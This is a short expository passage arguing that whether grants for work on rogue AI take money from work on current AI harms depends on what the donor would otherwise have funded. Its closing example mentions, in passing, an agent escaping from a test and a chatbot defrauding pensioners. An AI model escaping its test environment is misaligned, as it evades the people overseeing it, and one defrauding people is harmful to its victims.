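Whether a grant for work on rogue AI takes money away from work on AI's current harms depends on what the donor would have done otherwise. A foundation that moves $10 million from a programme on biased algorithms to one on rogue AI leaves less for people whom algorithms already treat unfairly. If the money comes from an AI company's founder who would have invested it in another start-up, those people lose no funding. Some projects help with both kinds of harm. For example, a public office that investigates AI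 incidents could look into a chatbot that defrauds pensioners as well as an agent that escapes from a test.
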